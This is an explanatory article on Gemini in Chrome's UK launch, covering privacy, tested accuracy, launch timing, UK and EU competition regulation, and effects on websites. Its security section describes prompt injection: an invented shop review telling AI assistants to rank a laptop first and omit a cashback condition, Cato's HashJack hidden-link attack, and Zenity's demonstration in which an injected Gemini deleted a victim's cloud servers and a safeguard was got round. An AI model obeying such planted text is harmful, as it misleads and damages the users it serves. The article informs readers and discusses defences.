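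Several of the risks in the ICO's report apply to a browser assistant even without auto browse. One is that a system processes more personal information than a task needs, as might happen when a whole tenancy agreement is sent to answer a question about one clause. Others are the unintended use of especially sensitive data, such as health information, and the concentration of a great deal of information in a personal assistant. Organisations remain responsible for the agentic AI they use, so a letting agency whose staff open tenants' files beside Gemini can't leave compliance to Google.

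The ICO's report on agentic AI doesn't create new obligations. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* noted that the ICO explicitly said the report wasn't guidance. Firmer rules may follow, since SCL's *ICO issues report on agentic AI* reported that the ICO was developing a statutory code on AI and automated decision-making.

### Is "only when you ask" a good enough answer?

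Terms.Law, a legal information website, criticises the consumer version of Gemini, though not the UK launch in particular. It points out that Chrome can read the content and address of the current tab, and advises people to disable any connections they don't need. It also warns that deleting activity doesn't remove chats already chosen for human review, or take data out of a model that Google has already trained on it.

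Google responds to worries about control by saying that Gemini in Chrome "assists only when you ask". That is a reasonable reply to someone who fears that the assistant is reading every page they visit, but it's a little too strong. Google warns in its privacy notice, which covers Gemini in Chrome and the other versions of Gemini, that Gemini may activate by accident, for example after a stray touch or a noise that sounds like "Hey Google". The reply also doesn't address Terms.Law's objections, which are mostly about what happens after the user has asked. The tenant, for example, asked a question but may not have meant to share the landlord's bank details.

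Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is harder to follow in a browser that shares the current page by default than in a chatbot, where people have to type or upload whatever they share. A solicitor who asks Gemini a question with a client's file open, for example, could share the file without typing any of it. Terms.Law advises lawyers, accountants and clinicians to treat consumer Gemini as "a public channel" until they have business terms in place.

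## How accurate are its answers?

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of Gemini in Chrome, so there is no reliable figure for how often it makes mistakes. Google described how its testers used the assistant, but didn't say how many there were or give an error rate. The available evidence is a few journalists' trials and some larger studies of chatbots, including the separate Gemini app. In those studies, the chatbots mostly had to answer without an open web page.

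### Hands-on trials

The most detailed trial is in Android Authority's *Gemini's new sidebar in Chrome is surprisingly helpful* (January 2026). The reviewer opened a page of Windows laptops on the website of Best Buy, an American retailer, and asked whether any had Panther Lake, Intel's newest laptop chip. Gemini answered that the chips had recently gone on sale but that the page mostly listed older models, and it suggested where to find the newer ones. The reviewer judged this correct, though "mostly" leaves it unclear whether any laptop on the page had the chip.

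The reviewer then shared four tabs and asked which laptops had a Ryzen processor, and Gemini picked out the right ones. The question was fairly easy because shops usually put the processor in the product's title.

Image editing went less well. The reviewer asked what a living room would look like with many more Nanoleaf decorative wall lights and got a list of design ideas. A second request, for a picture, also returned text. Gemini produced an image only on the third request, when the reviewer told it to use Nano Banana.

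In July, another Android Authority writer asked Gemini to compare two gaming laptops in open tabs. It summarised both clearly and suggested which was better value. The writer didn't report checking the summary against the pages, so the trial shows that Gemini can compare tabs, but not whether its answer was right.

These are single cases, and a short trial can easily miss an occasional fault. An assistant that gets one answer in twenty wrong would still have about a three in four chance of answering five questions correctly.

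### How has Gemini done in larger tests?

The largest relevant study is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about the news to the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. Journalists graded 2,709 answers, 675 of them from Gemini. They found a significant problem in 76% of Gemini's answers, about twice the rate of the next worst assistant, Copilot.

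Poor sourcing accounts for most of that 76%. In 72% of its answers, Gemini had a significant sourcing problem, such as a link that didn't support the claim or no link at all. It was about as accurate as its rivals, since all four assistants had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. The accuracy figure is more relevant to someone asking about an open page, because they already know where the information should have come from.

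Even that figure may not apply to Gemini in Chrome today. The study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model than the one Google put in the browser in January 2026. The broadcasters also told the assistants to use the broadcasters' reporting where possible, which few users would do, and had their own journalists mark the answers.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of Gemini's answers with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, and the share that left out important context fell from 36% to 5%, but sourcing stayed about as bad. These percentages are approximate because the BBC's second round had only 237 answers from all four assistants, or roughly 60 each. The EBU was still citing the 2025 study in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), and doesn't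 seem to have published a repeat.

In September 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools from a UK location. Its experts gave Gemini 69 out of 100. Perplexity scored highest, with 71, and Meta AI lowest, with 55. The score combines accuracy with qualities such as clarity and usefulness, so it doesn't mean that 69% of Gemini's answers were correct.

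Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* gives examples from the same test. One question mentioned a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the real limit was £20,000. Gemini corrected the mistake, which ChatGPT and Copilot missed. But Gemini also advised a customer to withhold money from a builder who had done a bad job. Which? doesn't recommend this, because it could put the customer in breach of contract.

In a 2026 test of 15 personal finance questions, Which? ranked Gemini first of five tools, with 68% overall and 67% for accuracy. One question was about travel insurance for existing medical conditions and didn't mention the UK. Gemini answered that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally ask about conditions from at least the past two to five years. Someone who relied on that answer could fail to declare an illness and have a claim refused.

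Google objected that 15 questions weren't a representative sample. That's a fair reason not to treat 67% as Gemini's general accuracy, but the insurance answer was still wrong for a UK customer.

Two other tests of chatbots in general had mixed results. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact put questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, then analysed their answers to 22 of them. Many answers were accurate, but some were outdated or presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied in all four. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In it, popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines.

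### Does it help to have the page open?

Most of those tests left the chatbot to find the facts itself. It had to rely on its training or search the web, choose sources and write an answer, and could go wrong at any stage. In the EBU study, for example, Gemini named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, about five weeks after his death. A user who asked the same question with a news article about Pope Leo open would probably get the right answer, because the text Gemini received would include the new pope's name.

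So Gemini in Chrome should make fewer mistakes about the contents of a page you have open than the broadcasters and Which? found with open questions, though it's unknown how many fewer. Gemini can still misreport a good source. In another example from the EBU study, it cited a White House page about American tariffs on Canada and Mexico, but wrote that they applied to goods "including fentanyl-related items". According to the page, the tariffs were a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini may have read only part of the page, which could also happen in Chrome.

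Omissions are probably the hardest errors to notice, because everything in the answer can be true. Suppose a broadband page advertises a 24-month contract at £28 a month, and the small print adds £4 a month every April. A summary that gives only the first price suggests a total of £672, but a customer who signs up in July would pay £744.

Gemini can also credit a statement to the wrong person or change its wording. In the EBU study, 20% of the 290 Gemini answers that contained direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes. One answer described Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, as "Putin's bridgehead in the EU", a phrase that didn't appear in the source Gemini cited. On a shopping page, Gemini might similarly present a manufacturer's claim about battery life as a reviewer's finding.

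Gemini could also mix up information from different tabs. The Android Authority reviewer liked that Chrome keeps a separate conversation for each tab, because this should stop Gemini from confusing one laptop with another. But it doesn't help when comparing pages, because the user has to bring them all into one conversation. Yle, Finland's public broadcaster, told the EBU that assistants often combined news articles from different dates into a misleading account. Someone with Monday's and Thursday's reports of a flood open could get an answer that combines Monday's death toll with Thursday's list of affected towns.

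Gemini can also add information from outside the page. In the Best Buy trial, its suggestions for where to find newer laptops probably didn't come from the page the reviewer had open. This extra information can be useful, but it carries the same risks as answers to open questions. Asking Gemini to use only the shared pages should reduce those risks but may not eliminate them.

Someone can also write a page to mislead the assistant on purpose, which the next section covers.

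### Can it give the right answer every time?

An assistant that usually answers a question correctly may still get it wrong on another try. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this with 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in groups of four closely related versions. They built each group from a question that at least one of five AI models, including two Gemini models, had got wrong at least once in four tries.

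The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which required them to be right on repeated tries and on all the question versions in a group. One model scored below 19% on that measure. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, noted that a model from one of Google's rivals came first.

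A large comparison table has a similar problem, because even a low error rate per cell can leave a mistake somewhere in the table, and one wrong cell can lead to a bad decision. If each cell had a 97% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, a 12-cell table would be completely correct about 69% of the time, and a 44-cell table about 26% of the time. The real figures for Gemini in Chrome could be much better or worse, since copying a price from a page is a different task from answering the exam's questions, and mistakes tend to cluster on badly laid-out pages.

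### Charts and pictures

Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of the wrong answers in their exam involved visual perception. That is a share of the models' mistakes, not the rate at which they got picture questions wrong. One question was how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them, and another was the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

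Reading a chart takes some of the same skills, such as matching a line to its colour in the key, counting the marks on an axis and judging where a bar ends. Gemini in Chrome is therefore probably less reliable when a page's facts are in a chart than when they are in a sentence, although the exam didn't test the browser assistant. Choosing a model that reasons for longer may not help much.

The same caution applies to other information that websites publish as pictures, such as a clothing size guide, a photographed menu or the coloured energy label on a fridge. If the page also gives the information in a table or written specification, the user can ask Gemini to use that instead. A chart's publisher may offer the data as a download. Otherwise, the user should read the value from the chart themselves, particularly if two lines are close together or have similar colours.

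### How much checking is enough?

Someone using Gemini to decide whether a long article is worth reading needs to check little more than that it has the right tab, because a poor summary would only waste a few minutes.

Before a purchase, a buyer should take more care. Besides checking the figures for the likely choices, they can ask Gemini about extra charges, price rises and exclusions, then look for them on the page. In the broadband example, that question might bring up the April increase that the first answer left out. Another quick check is to ask again in a new chat, with slightly different wording. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but matching answers could share the same mistake, so this doesn't replace checking the page.

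For legal, medical or major financial questions, users should read the relevant part of the original page in full, including definitions and exceptions. They should also check its date and whether it applies to their part of the UK. Which? recommends stating the location in the question, for example "in Scotland", comparing the answer with at least one other source, and consulting a professional before making major financial decisions or taking legal action. Someone buying travel insurance, for instance, should answer the insurer's own medical questions and ring the insurer if it isn't clear whether an old illness counts.

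## Can a web page trick the assistant?

A web page can sometimes trick Gemini. When Gemini reads a page, whoever wrote it may be able to influence what Gemini does next. This is called prompt injection, and nobody has yet found a complete defence against it. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, a post from Google's Chrome security team, called the model that plans auto browse's steps "inherently vulnerable" to prompt injection.

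The weakness arises because the language model receives the user's question and the text of the pages as one long input. Training makes the model likely to treat the question as a request and the pages as material to work on, but nothing inside it enforces that distinction. The model may therefore follow a sentence on a page that reads like an instruction. A spreadsheet, by contrast, doesn't act on the words "delete this file" when someone types them into a cell.

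*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate may get an interview by hiding a message to the model in their CV. Website databases have a similar weakness, called SQL injection, which lets attackers type commands into an ordinary form. Developers can fix that by making the database treat form entries only as data. David C argues that language models can't separate data from instructions in this way, so prompt injection may never be fully fixed.

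### A review written for the assistant

In the earlier example of three invented laptops, a dishonest seller might want the Cedar 15 to win the comparison. The seller could post a customer review on its page, mostly praising the screen but also instructing AI assistants to rank the Cedar first and leave out the cashback condition.

A shopper who noticed that part would find it odd and ignore it, but Gemini receives it along with the specifications. If the trick works, the table gives the Cedar's price as £699, when the buyer has to pay £799 and claim £100 back. A sentence underneath recommends the Cedar, and the answer looks like any other. The shop may not know about the instructions, because anyone who can post a review can plant them. Parker says they can appear in user reviews, on malicious sites and in content that one website embeds from another.

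A review that falsely claims a 20-hour battery life misleads Gemini the same way it would mislead a person, but it isn't prompt injection. Checking the figures against the manufacturer's specifications helps with both false claims and prompt injection, though a biased recommendation is harder to check than a price.

Many attempts will fail. Google has trained Gemini on known attacks and uses a technique called spotlighting to make the model much more likely to follow the user's instructions than those on a page.

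### How much harm could it do in the UK?

The harm depends on what Gemini can access and do. UK users almost certainly don't have auto browse, which rules out the worst cases for now.

| Harm | With the functions launched in the UK | With auto browse |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted answer | Possible in any summary or comparison | Could also affect which sites and products Gemini chooses |
| Disclosure of private information | Possible, but the user would probably have to click a link or send a message | Gemini could enter the information on a website itself |
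| Unwanted action | Mostly limited to Google services, such as a false calendar entry | Could include purchases, forms and changes to accounts where the user is signed in |

The middle column is partly inferred from what the UK functions can do. The UK version of Gemini can also read private information, including shared tabs and, if the user connects it, Gmail. To steal any of it, an attacker also needs a way to get it out. Without auto browse, Gemini can't fill in a form on the attacker's website, but it can put a link in its answer or a paragraph in an email draft. The user might not look closely at either.

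A 2025 test by the security company Cato Networks provides direct evidence for the first kind of harm. Cato tested whether instructions hidden in a link to a legitimate website could influence five browser assistants. Help Net Security's *New “HashJack” attack can hijack AI browsers and assistants* reported that most of the tests worked on Gemini in Chrome, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser, but not on the assistants from Anthropic and OpenAI. The possible results included links to fraudulent sites and wrong advice about medicine doses. Cato's Vitaly Simonovich thought widespread attacks were unlikely because the victim has to open the link and then ask the assistant a question.

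Microsoft and Perplexity fixed the problem. Google reproduced it within two days of receiving the report but, according to Cato Networks (2025), closed a second report in October 2025 as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)". Simonovich said Google told Cato that it doesn't treat misleading or even harmful answers as security vulnerabilities, and regards the effect as "social engineering".

Google has a point, because a wrong answer doesn't by itself give an attacker access to anything. But a distorted answer is the most likely result of prompt injection for UK users, and Google didn't count it as a security flaw. Cato ran its test before Google moved the assistant to Gemini 3, so the current version may resist prompt injection better. Cato doesn't seem to have published a repeat of the test.

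### What does Google promise?

In the UK announcement, Dsilva promised training against "known threats" and a confirmation before sensitive actions. Google is more cautious on its help page for auto browse, where it calls the function experimental and says its safeguards "do not guarantee protection against all risks". It also tells users "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", including unexpected purchases.

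These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the announcement would probably expect more protection than Google offers. The sentence about responsibility concerns auto browse, so it doesn't directly apply to a UK user who asks for a summary. The technical limit still applies, because Gemini has to read untrusted pages both to browse and to summarise.

The word "known" in the announcement is important. David C warns against relying on filters that block familiar attacks, because attackers can rephrase them endlessly. Training is better than a filter here because a model can learn to resist new attacks that resemble those it has seen. Even so, *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, notes that a fixed set of attacks understates what an attacker can do. Real attackers can keep adjusting the wording until something works.

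Parker describes an automated system that Google uses to look for new attacks. It starts with examples from security researchers, uses language models to produce more, and measures how often they succeed against the agent in Chrome. Parker doesn't give the success rate.

Parker also describes several defences built for auto browse. One is a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action the first model proposes. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so the text of a malicious review can't reach it directly. If the user asked for a laptop and the first model proposes opening their bank's website, the critic should refuse. It would probably help less with the dishonest Cedar review, because putting a laptop in the basket is what the user wanted.

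Another defence limits which websites the agent can use for each task. Google planned one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type, but began with a version that didn't separate them. A detector also checks every page for prompt injection while the agent is working, though Parker concedes it can't catch everything. Google offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

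### What have outside researchers found?

No independent researcher seems to have published a figure for how often prompt injection succeeds against Gemini in Chrome. Two groups did report security results on it in 2026, but their work was mainly about assistants that can act on websites.

In April, a team at the University of Washington presented a study of whether seven AI browsers weakened the same-origin policy, the rule that stops one website from reading another's data. This rule lets a person have an unsafe site open in one tab and their bank account in another. An AI agent that reads both tabs could carry information between them.

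The researchers found that four of the browsers, including Chrome with Gemini, created the conditions for this kind of theft. They completed an attack only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, so the study didn't demonstrate a theft in Chrome. Browsers that gave their agents fewer permissions were generally safer. David Kohlbrenner, one of the senior authors, concluded that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public". His colleague Franziska Roesner said the team's exchanges with Google had been good, but that making these browsers safe was still an open question. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes a rival browser, paid for part of the research.

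The other, more alarming result came in August, when Zenity Labs, an Israeli security company, demonstrated attacks on five AI browsers at the Black Hat security conference. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reported that the attacks required no clicks from the victim. In the demonstration against Gemini in Chrome, the assistant deleted working servers in the victim's account with Amazon's cloud service, according to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*. A safeguard activated, but Zenity quickly got round it.

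Zenity had told Google and the other companies beforehand. Some issued fixes and others said their products were working as intended, but Notebookcheck didn't report which response Google gave. A demonstration like this proves that an attack is possible under conditions the researchers chose, and a security company has reason to choose a dramatic example. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against ordinary users. UK users who have only the side panel shouldn't be exposed to this outcome, because Gemini would have to operate the cloud account for them.

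Browser extensions, the small programs people add to Chrome, are a separate risk. *Chrome security flaw enabled spying via Gemini Live assistant* (Paganini, 2026) describes CVE-2026-0628, a flaw that could have let a malicious extension misuse the Gemini panel until Google fixed it in January 2026. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a later flaw, BragJack, that could have let extensions manipulate AI agents in Chrome and several rival products. Chrome and Edge had fixes by 22 September, according to *たった1つの拡張機能で5つのWebブラウザーのAIを乗っ取れちゃう!?* (2026) from the Japanese software site 窓の杜. Keeping Chrome up to date and removing unused extensions are sensible precautions whether or not someone uses Gemini.

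### Is it enough to ask the user first?

A UK user is most likely to see a confirmation request when Gemini is about to add a calendar event. Auto browse has many more of these requests. Google says Gemini "aims to ask" before it starts a task, sends a message, changes the user's data, submits a form, schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health data. Besides making the final payment, the user may have to accept terms of service or create an account themselves.

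The argument for relying on the user's approval is that a malicious page may be able to manipulate the model but can't click the approval button for the user. Some checks also don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, before the agent opens a banking site, Chrome compares the address with a fixed list of sensitive sites. David C recommends this kind of protection because the wording on a page doesn't change the list.

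But a confirmation request can't help unless it appears. For purchases and messages, Parker wrote only that the agent "will try to pause". Notebookcheck reported that one of Zenity's attacks worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome even in a mode that asks before acting. Gemini has different safeguards and might have done better, but the attack shows that an ask-first mode can fail.

Gemini also asks for approval only after the buyer has made a choice. A buyer who trusts the distorted table will choose the Cedar and confirm it when asked. The request is accurate, but the buyer still pays £100 more today than they expected. Gemini doesn't ask for confirmation before giving a summary, because it doesn't need permission to answer a question.

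The user also has to notice what is wrong. An email draft might have the right recipient and subject but include a paragraph from another tab, and someone who checks only the first line will send it. People probably read less carefully after approving twenty harmless requests, so more confirmations could make each one less useful.

A more specific warning might help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five AI browsers and found that they often moved private data from one website to another, sometimes without any attack. The browsers they name as examples don't include Gemini in Chrome. They built a guard that records which site each piece of data came from and asks the user before the agent enters it on a different site. In their tests, the guard stopped every unauthorised transfer to ask, and made the browser only about 2% to 6% slower.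 A hurried person could still give the wrong answer, but "This contains information from your bank. Send it to this shop?" is easier to answer well than "Continue?"

Google tells auto browse users that monitoring their tasks is the most important protection, and that its safeguards, which include confirmations, "aren't intended to replace your monitoring". This makes auto browse somewhat less appealing, since people hand over a long form partly to avoid watching it being filled in.

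David C cites a rule that developers should give a model no more privileges than the person whose text it is processing. A stranger who writes a product review can't read the shopper's email, so an assistant that has just read the review shouldn't be able to either. UK users can roughly follow this rule by keeping unfamiliar pages and Gmail in separate chats. Google also advises auto browse users to be extra watchful when Gemini uses Connected Apps in the same chat.

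If Memory is on, information from one chat may carry over into another. The University of Washington team found that some agents mixed information from different websites in their memory, which could let a malicious instruction take effect later. The university didn't say whether Gemini was one of them. A temporary chat is safer for a page the user has reason to distrust.

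## Why did the UK launch come ten months after the US one?

Google hasn't explained the timing, and no UK regulator seems to have either. Google offered Gemini in Chrome only in the US for almost six months after its general release there, then launched it in Canada, India and New Zealand. The UK launch came four months later, and only that part of the delay needs a reason specific to the UK. The most likely reason is that Google wanted to settle questions of UK law first, probably about personal data, but this is an inference from the pattern of releases.

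### Where did Google launch it first?

AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US got Gemini in Chrome in May 2025. On 18 September, Torres (2025) announced in *Go behind the browser with Chrome’s new AI features* that Google was opening it to everyone in the US who used Chrome in English on a Mac or Windows computer.

| Date | Who got the desktop version | iPhone version at the same time? |
|---|---|---|
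| May 2025 | Paying subscribers in the US | No |
| 18 September 2025 | Mac and Windows users in the US | No, it followed in December |
| 11 March 2026 | Canada, India and New Zealand | Yes |
| 20 April 2026 | Asia-Pacific, including Australia, Indonesia, Japan and South Korea | Yes, except in Japan |
| By 10 June 2026 | Latin America, Africa, the Middle East "and more" | Yes |
| 14 July 2026 | The UK | No, Google promised it for August |

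Google's posts give this order, although some copies don't show the day. 9to5Google (2026) dates the Asia-Pacific launch to 20 April. Engadget's *Gemini in Chrome expands further to Latin America and the Middle East* (2026) came out on 10 June, and Google told its business customers about that expansion six days later in *Gemini in Chrome expands to more languages and regions* (2026).

Some reports of the UK launch misstated the order in which places got Gemini in Chrome. Engadget put Latin America and the Middle East before Canada, India and New Zealand. PPC Land called the UK "a second national market", although Google already listed more than 160 countries and territories in June. Li's *Gemini in Chrome rolling out to the UK* gave the correct order.

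The antitrust case against Google may have affected the US date. Reuters' *Google adds Gemini to Chrome browser after avoiding antitrust breakup* (2025) noted that the September release came weeks after a federal judge decided not to make Google sell Chrome. Google had reason to hesitate before building its main AI product into a browser it might lose. But it had already given the assistant to subscribers during the case, so the threat of a sale can't have worried it much.

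### Did regulators hold it up?

The claim that regulatory delays held up the UK launch comes mainly from the news agency dpa. dpa's *Google keeps expanding Gemini in Chrome* said the launch followed "months of regulatory delays", but named no rule or regulator and quoted nobody. Dsilva gave no reason for the timing in Google's announcement.

"Regulatory delays" more likely means that Google took its time over legal questions than that a regulator stopped it from launching. A company doesn't normally need permission from the competition or data protection regulator to release an assistant in the UK. But it must consult the Information Commissioner's Office beforehand if its own assessment finds a high risk to people's data that it can't reduce. The Office then has up to eight weeks to respond, or 14 in a complex case. A consultation would fit inside the four months between the Canadian and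 UK launches, but nobody seems to have reported one.

Language and technical readiness don't explain the four months very well. Gemini in Chrome worked in English from the start, and *Expanding Chrome's AI experiences to India, New Zealand and Canada* (D'Silva, 2026) announced support for more than 50 additional languages in March. People in the UK could already use the separate Gemini app, so Google had the means to serve them.

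The places that waited with the UK are a better clue. All 15 places that Google added to its help page between June and August were British: the UK, its three Crown dependencies and 11 overseas territories. It's hard to think of a technical reason for Bermuda and Jersey to wait for the UK. A lawyer's or manager's decision to hold back everything British would explain the delay, even though Bermuda and Jersey have their own data protection laws. Pitcairn was already on the June list, but Google may have forgotten to hold it back.

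Google also launched Gemini in Chrome in the UK without Personal Intelligence, which draws on users' data in other Google services. In June, Google's *We’re expanding Gemini in Chrome to users in Latin America* announced the feature for paying desktop subscribers. Dsilva's UK post a month later repeated the point about remembering past conversations but didn't mention Personal Intelligence, and as of September Google was still withholding it from both the UK and the EU. This suggests that data protection was at least part of the reason for the delay.

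Google had left Europe out before, when it announced a worldwide launch of the Gemini phone app in May 2024. When the app later reached the UK and the EU together, Android Central's *Google's Gemini app finally expands to the UK and EU* reported that it appeared to have "overcome regulatory hurdles". The UK got Gemini in Chrome before the EU, so whatever was holding Google back in the EU either didn't apply in the UK or was easier to deal with there.

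The delay may simply reflect the order of the rollout, since Google was releasing the assistant in large regional batches and some countries had to be in the last one. Google had turned on Memory for UK users of Gemini in April, three months before it brought the assistant to Chrome there, so it can't have been avoiding every feature that uses personal data.

### Could competition law explain it?

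On 10 October 2025, three weeks after the general US release, the UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), designated Google as having strategic market status in general search and search advertising. Under rules in force since January 2025, the CMA can give this status to a firm if its power over a digital market is large and likely to last, and if its position there is strategically important. The CMA found that more than 90% of UK searches take place on Google.

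The status lets the CMA impose conduct requirements, which are binding rules on how the firm treats its users and other businesses. It isn't a finding of wrongdoing, and it doesn't by itself require the firm to change anything. It applies only to the activity the CMA has named, so Google's status in search doesn't automatically extend to its other products.

The CMA included AI Mode and AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results. It left out the Gemini assistant but said it would keep this decision under review because of "uncertainty over how the market is developing", and that it could change the scope after a consultation.

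The legal test suggests two likely reasons for the exclusion, which the CMA's announcement doesn't fully explain. People use Gemini to draft emails and edit pictures as well as to look things up, so it isn't simply a search service. Google's power in search is also much easier to establish than any power it has over assistants, because Gemini isn't the most popular assistant, as Engadget noted in July.

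The exclusion probably covers Gemini in Chrome, which runs on the same assistant, although the CMA decided on it before the browser version reached the UK. The boundary is a bit artificial, because the CMA can regulate AI Mode under the search designation when someone asks it for the "best laptop under £700", but apparently not Gemini in the side panel when it gets the same question.

According to the CMA's *Google's mobile platform*, Google received a second strategic market status designation, for phones and tablets, on 22 October 2025. It covers Google's mobile operating system, app distribution, mobile browser (Chrome) and browser engine (Blink), the software that turns a website's code into a visible page. Desktop Chrome also uses Blink, but the designation is for mobile browsers, so it doesn't clearly cover an assistant on a laptop.

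The iPhone version is closer to the scope of the CMA's mobile regulation, because Chrome on an iPhone is a mobile browser. This could be why Google launched on desktop first in the UK, after releasing both versions together in most of its earlier 2026 markets. But the evidence for this is thin. The commitments that the CMA accepted from Google in April 2026 covered how Google reviews and ranks apps and uses developers' data, and had no obvious connection to an AI side panel.

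The dates don't fit a competition explanation very well either. If Google was waiting to find out whether the CMA would include Gemini, it had the answer nine months before the UK launch. It might instead have been waiting for the conduct requirements the CMA imposed in June, since the launch came four weeks after the last of them, but those rules are about Google Search. The next section covers them.

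The timing of AI Mode's release is rough evidence that the designation wasn't the main obstacle. Torres said in September 2025 that AI Mode would come to Chrome's address bar in the US that month, and to more countries "in the weeks ahead". According to Cubbins, it reached UK address bars only in late August 2026. AI Mode, which the designation covers, therefore took about eleven months to reach the UK, while Gemini, which it doesn't cover, took ten. If the designation had been the main obstacle, Gemini should have arrived much sooner than AI Mode. The comparison isn't exact, because the UK version of AI Mode could use open tabs, which Google added only in February. Counting from then, AI Mode took six months, less time than Gemini, which is even harder to reconcile with the designation causing the delay.

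### Has the CMA changed its position since July?

The CMA doesn't seem to have brought Gemini into the search designation since the UK launch. On 23 September, the CMA (2026) said it had made three designations in search and mobile platforms since the regime began. Two apply to Google and one to Apple, for its mobile platform.

But the CMA is starting to treat AI assistants as a form of search. In the same announcement, it proposed that Google should let people choose an assistant such as ChatGPT or Perplexity as their search service on Android and in Chrome, if the assistant meets certain criteria. The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, said people were "increasingly using" assistants for search.

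This doesn't change Gemini's legal position, because the proposal is a rule for Google's search business, but it does make the exclusion harder to defend in the long run. If the CMA accepts that ChatGPT competes with Google Search, someone will ask why Google's own assistant isn't part of the same market. The CMA could reply that competing in a market is different from dominating it, and that ChatGPT's popularity is evidence that Gemini lacks entrenched power.

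The consultation closed on 9 October. The CMA published the responses on 26 October, including ones from Google, Microsoft and the Guardian's publisher (*Google's general search services*, CMA, 2026). On 5 November, *CMA still weighing responses on Google search user choice rule* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the CMA hadn't finished analysing them. The CMA expects to decide by the end of the year.

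### Why isn't it available in the EU?

In August 2026, Google's help page listed the UK but none of the 27 EU member states, nor Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Switzerland. Google doesn't seem to have announced an EU launch since then or explained the absence.

Neither language nor distance is the obstacle. The assistant already supports Estonian, Latvian and Slovenian, among other languages spoken mainly in countries where Google doesn't offer it, and Google had launched in Ukraine, Serbia and Moldova by June.

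The list follows the EU's legal borders quite closely. It includes New Caledonia and French Polynesia, which are French Pacific territories outside the EU, but not Réunion and Martinique, which are part of both France and the EU. Switzerland and the Dutch Caribbean island of Aruba are exceptions, as both are outside the EU but not on the list. Still, the pattern suggests that EU law is the main reason for the omissions.

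In June, Engadget blamed the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and said an AI that reads browser data has to keep it "within the bloc". It cited no source, and companies can in fact send personal data abroad if they protect it in an approved way. The UK GDPR is still very similar to the EU's version, so if the law prohibited the assistant, Google would have had trouble launching it in the UK too. The law may have slowed both launches, but it doesn't explain why the UK has the assistant and the EU doesn't.

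The Digital Markets Act is a better candidate, because the UK has no direct copy of it. This EU law sets rules for the largest technology companies, and the EU brought Chrome under it in 2023. It restricts these companies from combining personal data from different services without the user's consent. An assistant that uses a page from Chrome with Maps or YouTube could easily be subject to that rule. Google could ask for consent, so the Act wouldn't forbid the assistant, but it might require a different design.

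The Act can also require a company to give rivals the same access its own products have. On 16 July, two days after the UK launch, the European Commission ordered Google to do this for AI services on Android. According to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026), rival assistants must get access to 11 features, including voice activation and the ability to act across apps. Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027. It replied that the requirements "risk undermining vital privacy and security guardrails for millions of Europeans".

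The order doesn't mention desktop Chrome, but Google might reasonably expect similar demands if it put Gemini in the browser there. Supporters of the Act would welcome them. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, argues that regulators' choices now will decide whether one dominant firm provides the next generation of consumer AI. On this view, a later launch may be worth accepting if rival assistants then get a fair chance.

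Google's behaviour on Android is the main evidence against this explanation. MacRumors points out that Google launched Gemini on Android in the EU without waiting for regulators, and dealt with the consequences afterwards. Apple, by contrast, held its new Siri back from the EU and publicly blamed the Digital Markets Act. Google has criticised the Act too, so it's a little odd that it hasn't blamed it for the assistant's absence from Chrome in the EU. Perhaps Google became more cautious after its experience with Android, or is still preparing an EU version. Engadget reported in June that some users had seen the assistant in a test edition of Chrome, and thought it might reach Germany and France "soonish".

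## What does it change for websites, shops and rival services?

A website can lose income when Gemini summarises one of its pages, even though the visitor has already arrived. Nobody seems to have measured how much. The best evidence about AI and web traffic comes from Google Search, where the AI's answer appears before people choose a site, so that evidence doesn't apply directly to Gemini's side panel in Chrome.

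### How could a summary cost a site money?

Suppose, using invented figures, that a long review of washing machines carries six adverts, two near the top and four further down, and the site earns half a penny each time someone sees one. A reader who scrolls to the end earns the site 3p. If the reader sees only the top two adverts before asking Gemini which machine came out best and closing the tab, the site earns 1p. Its statistics count one visit in both cases.

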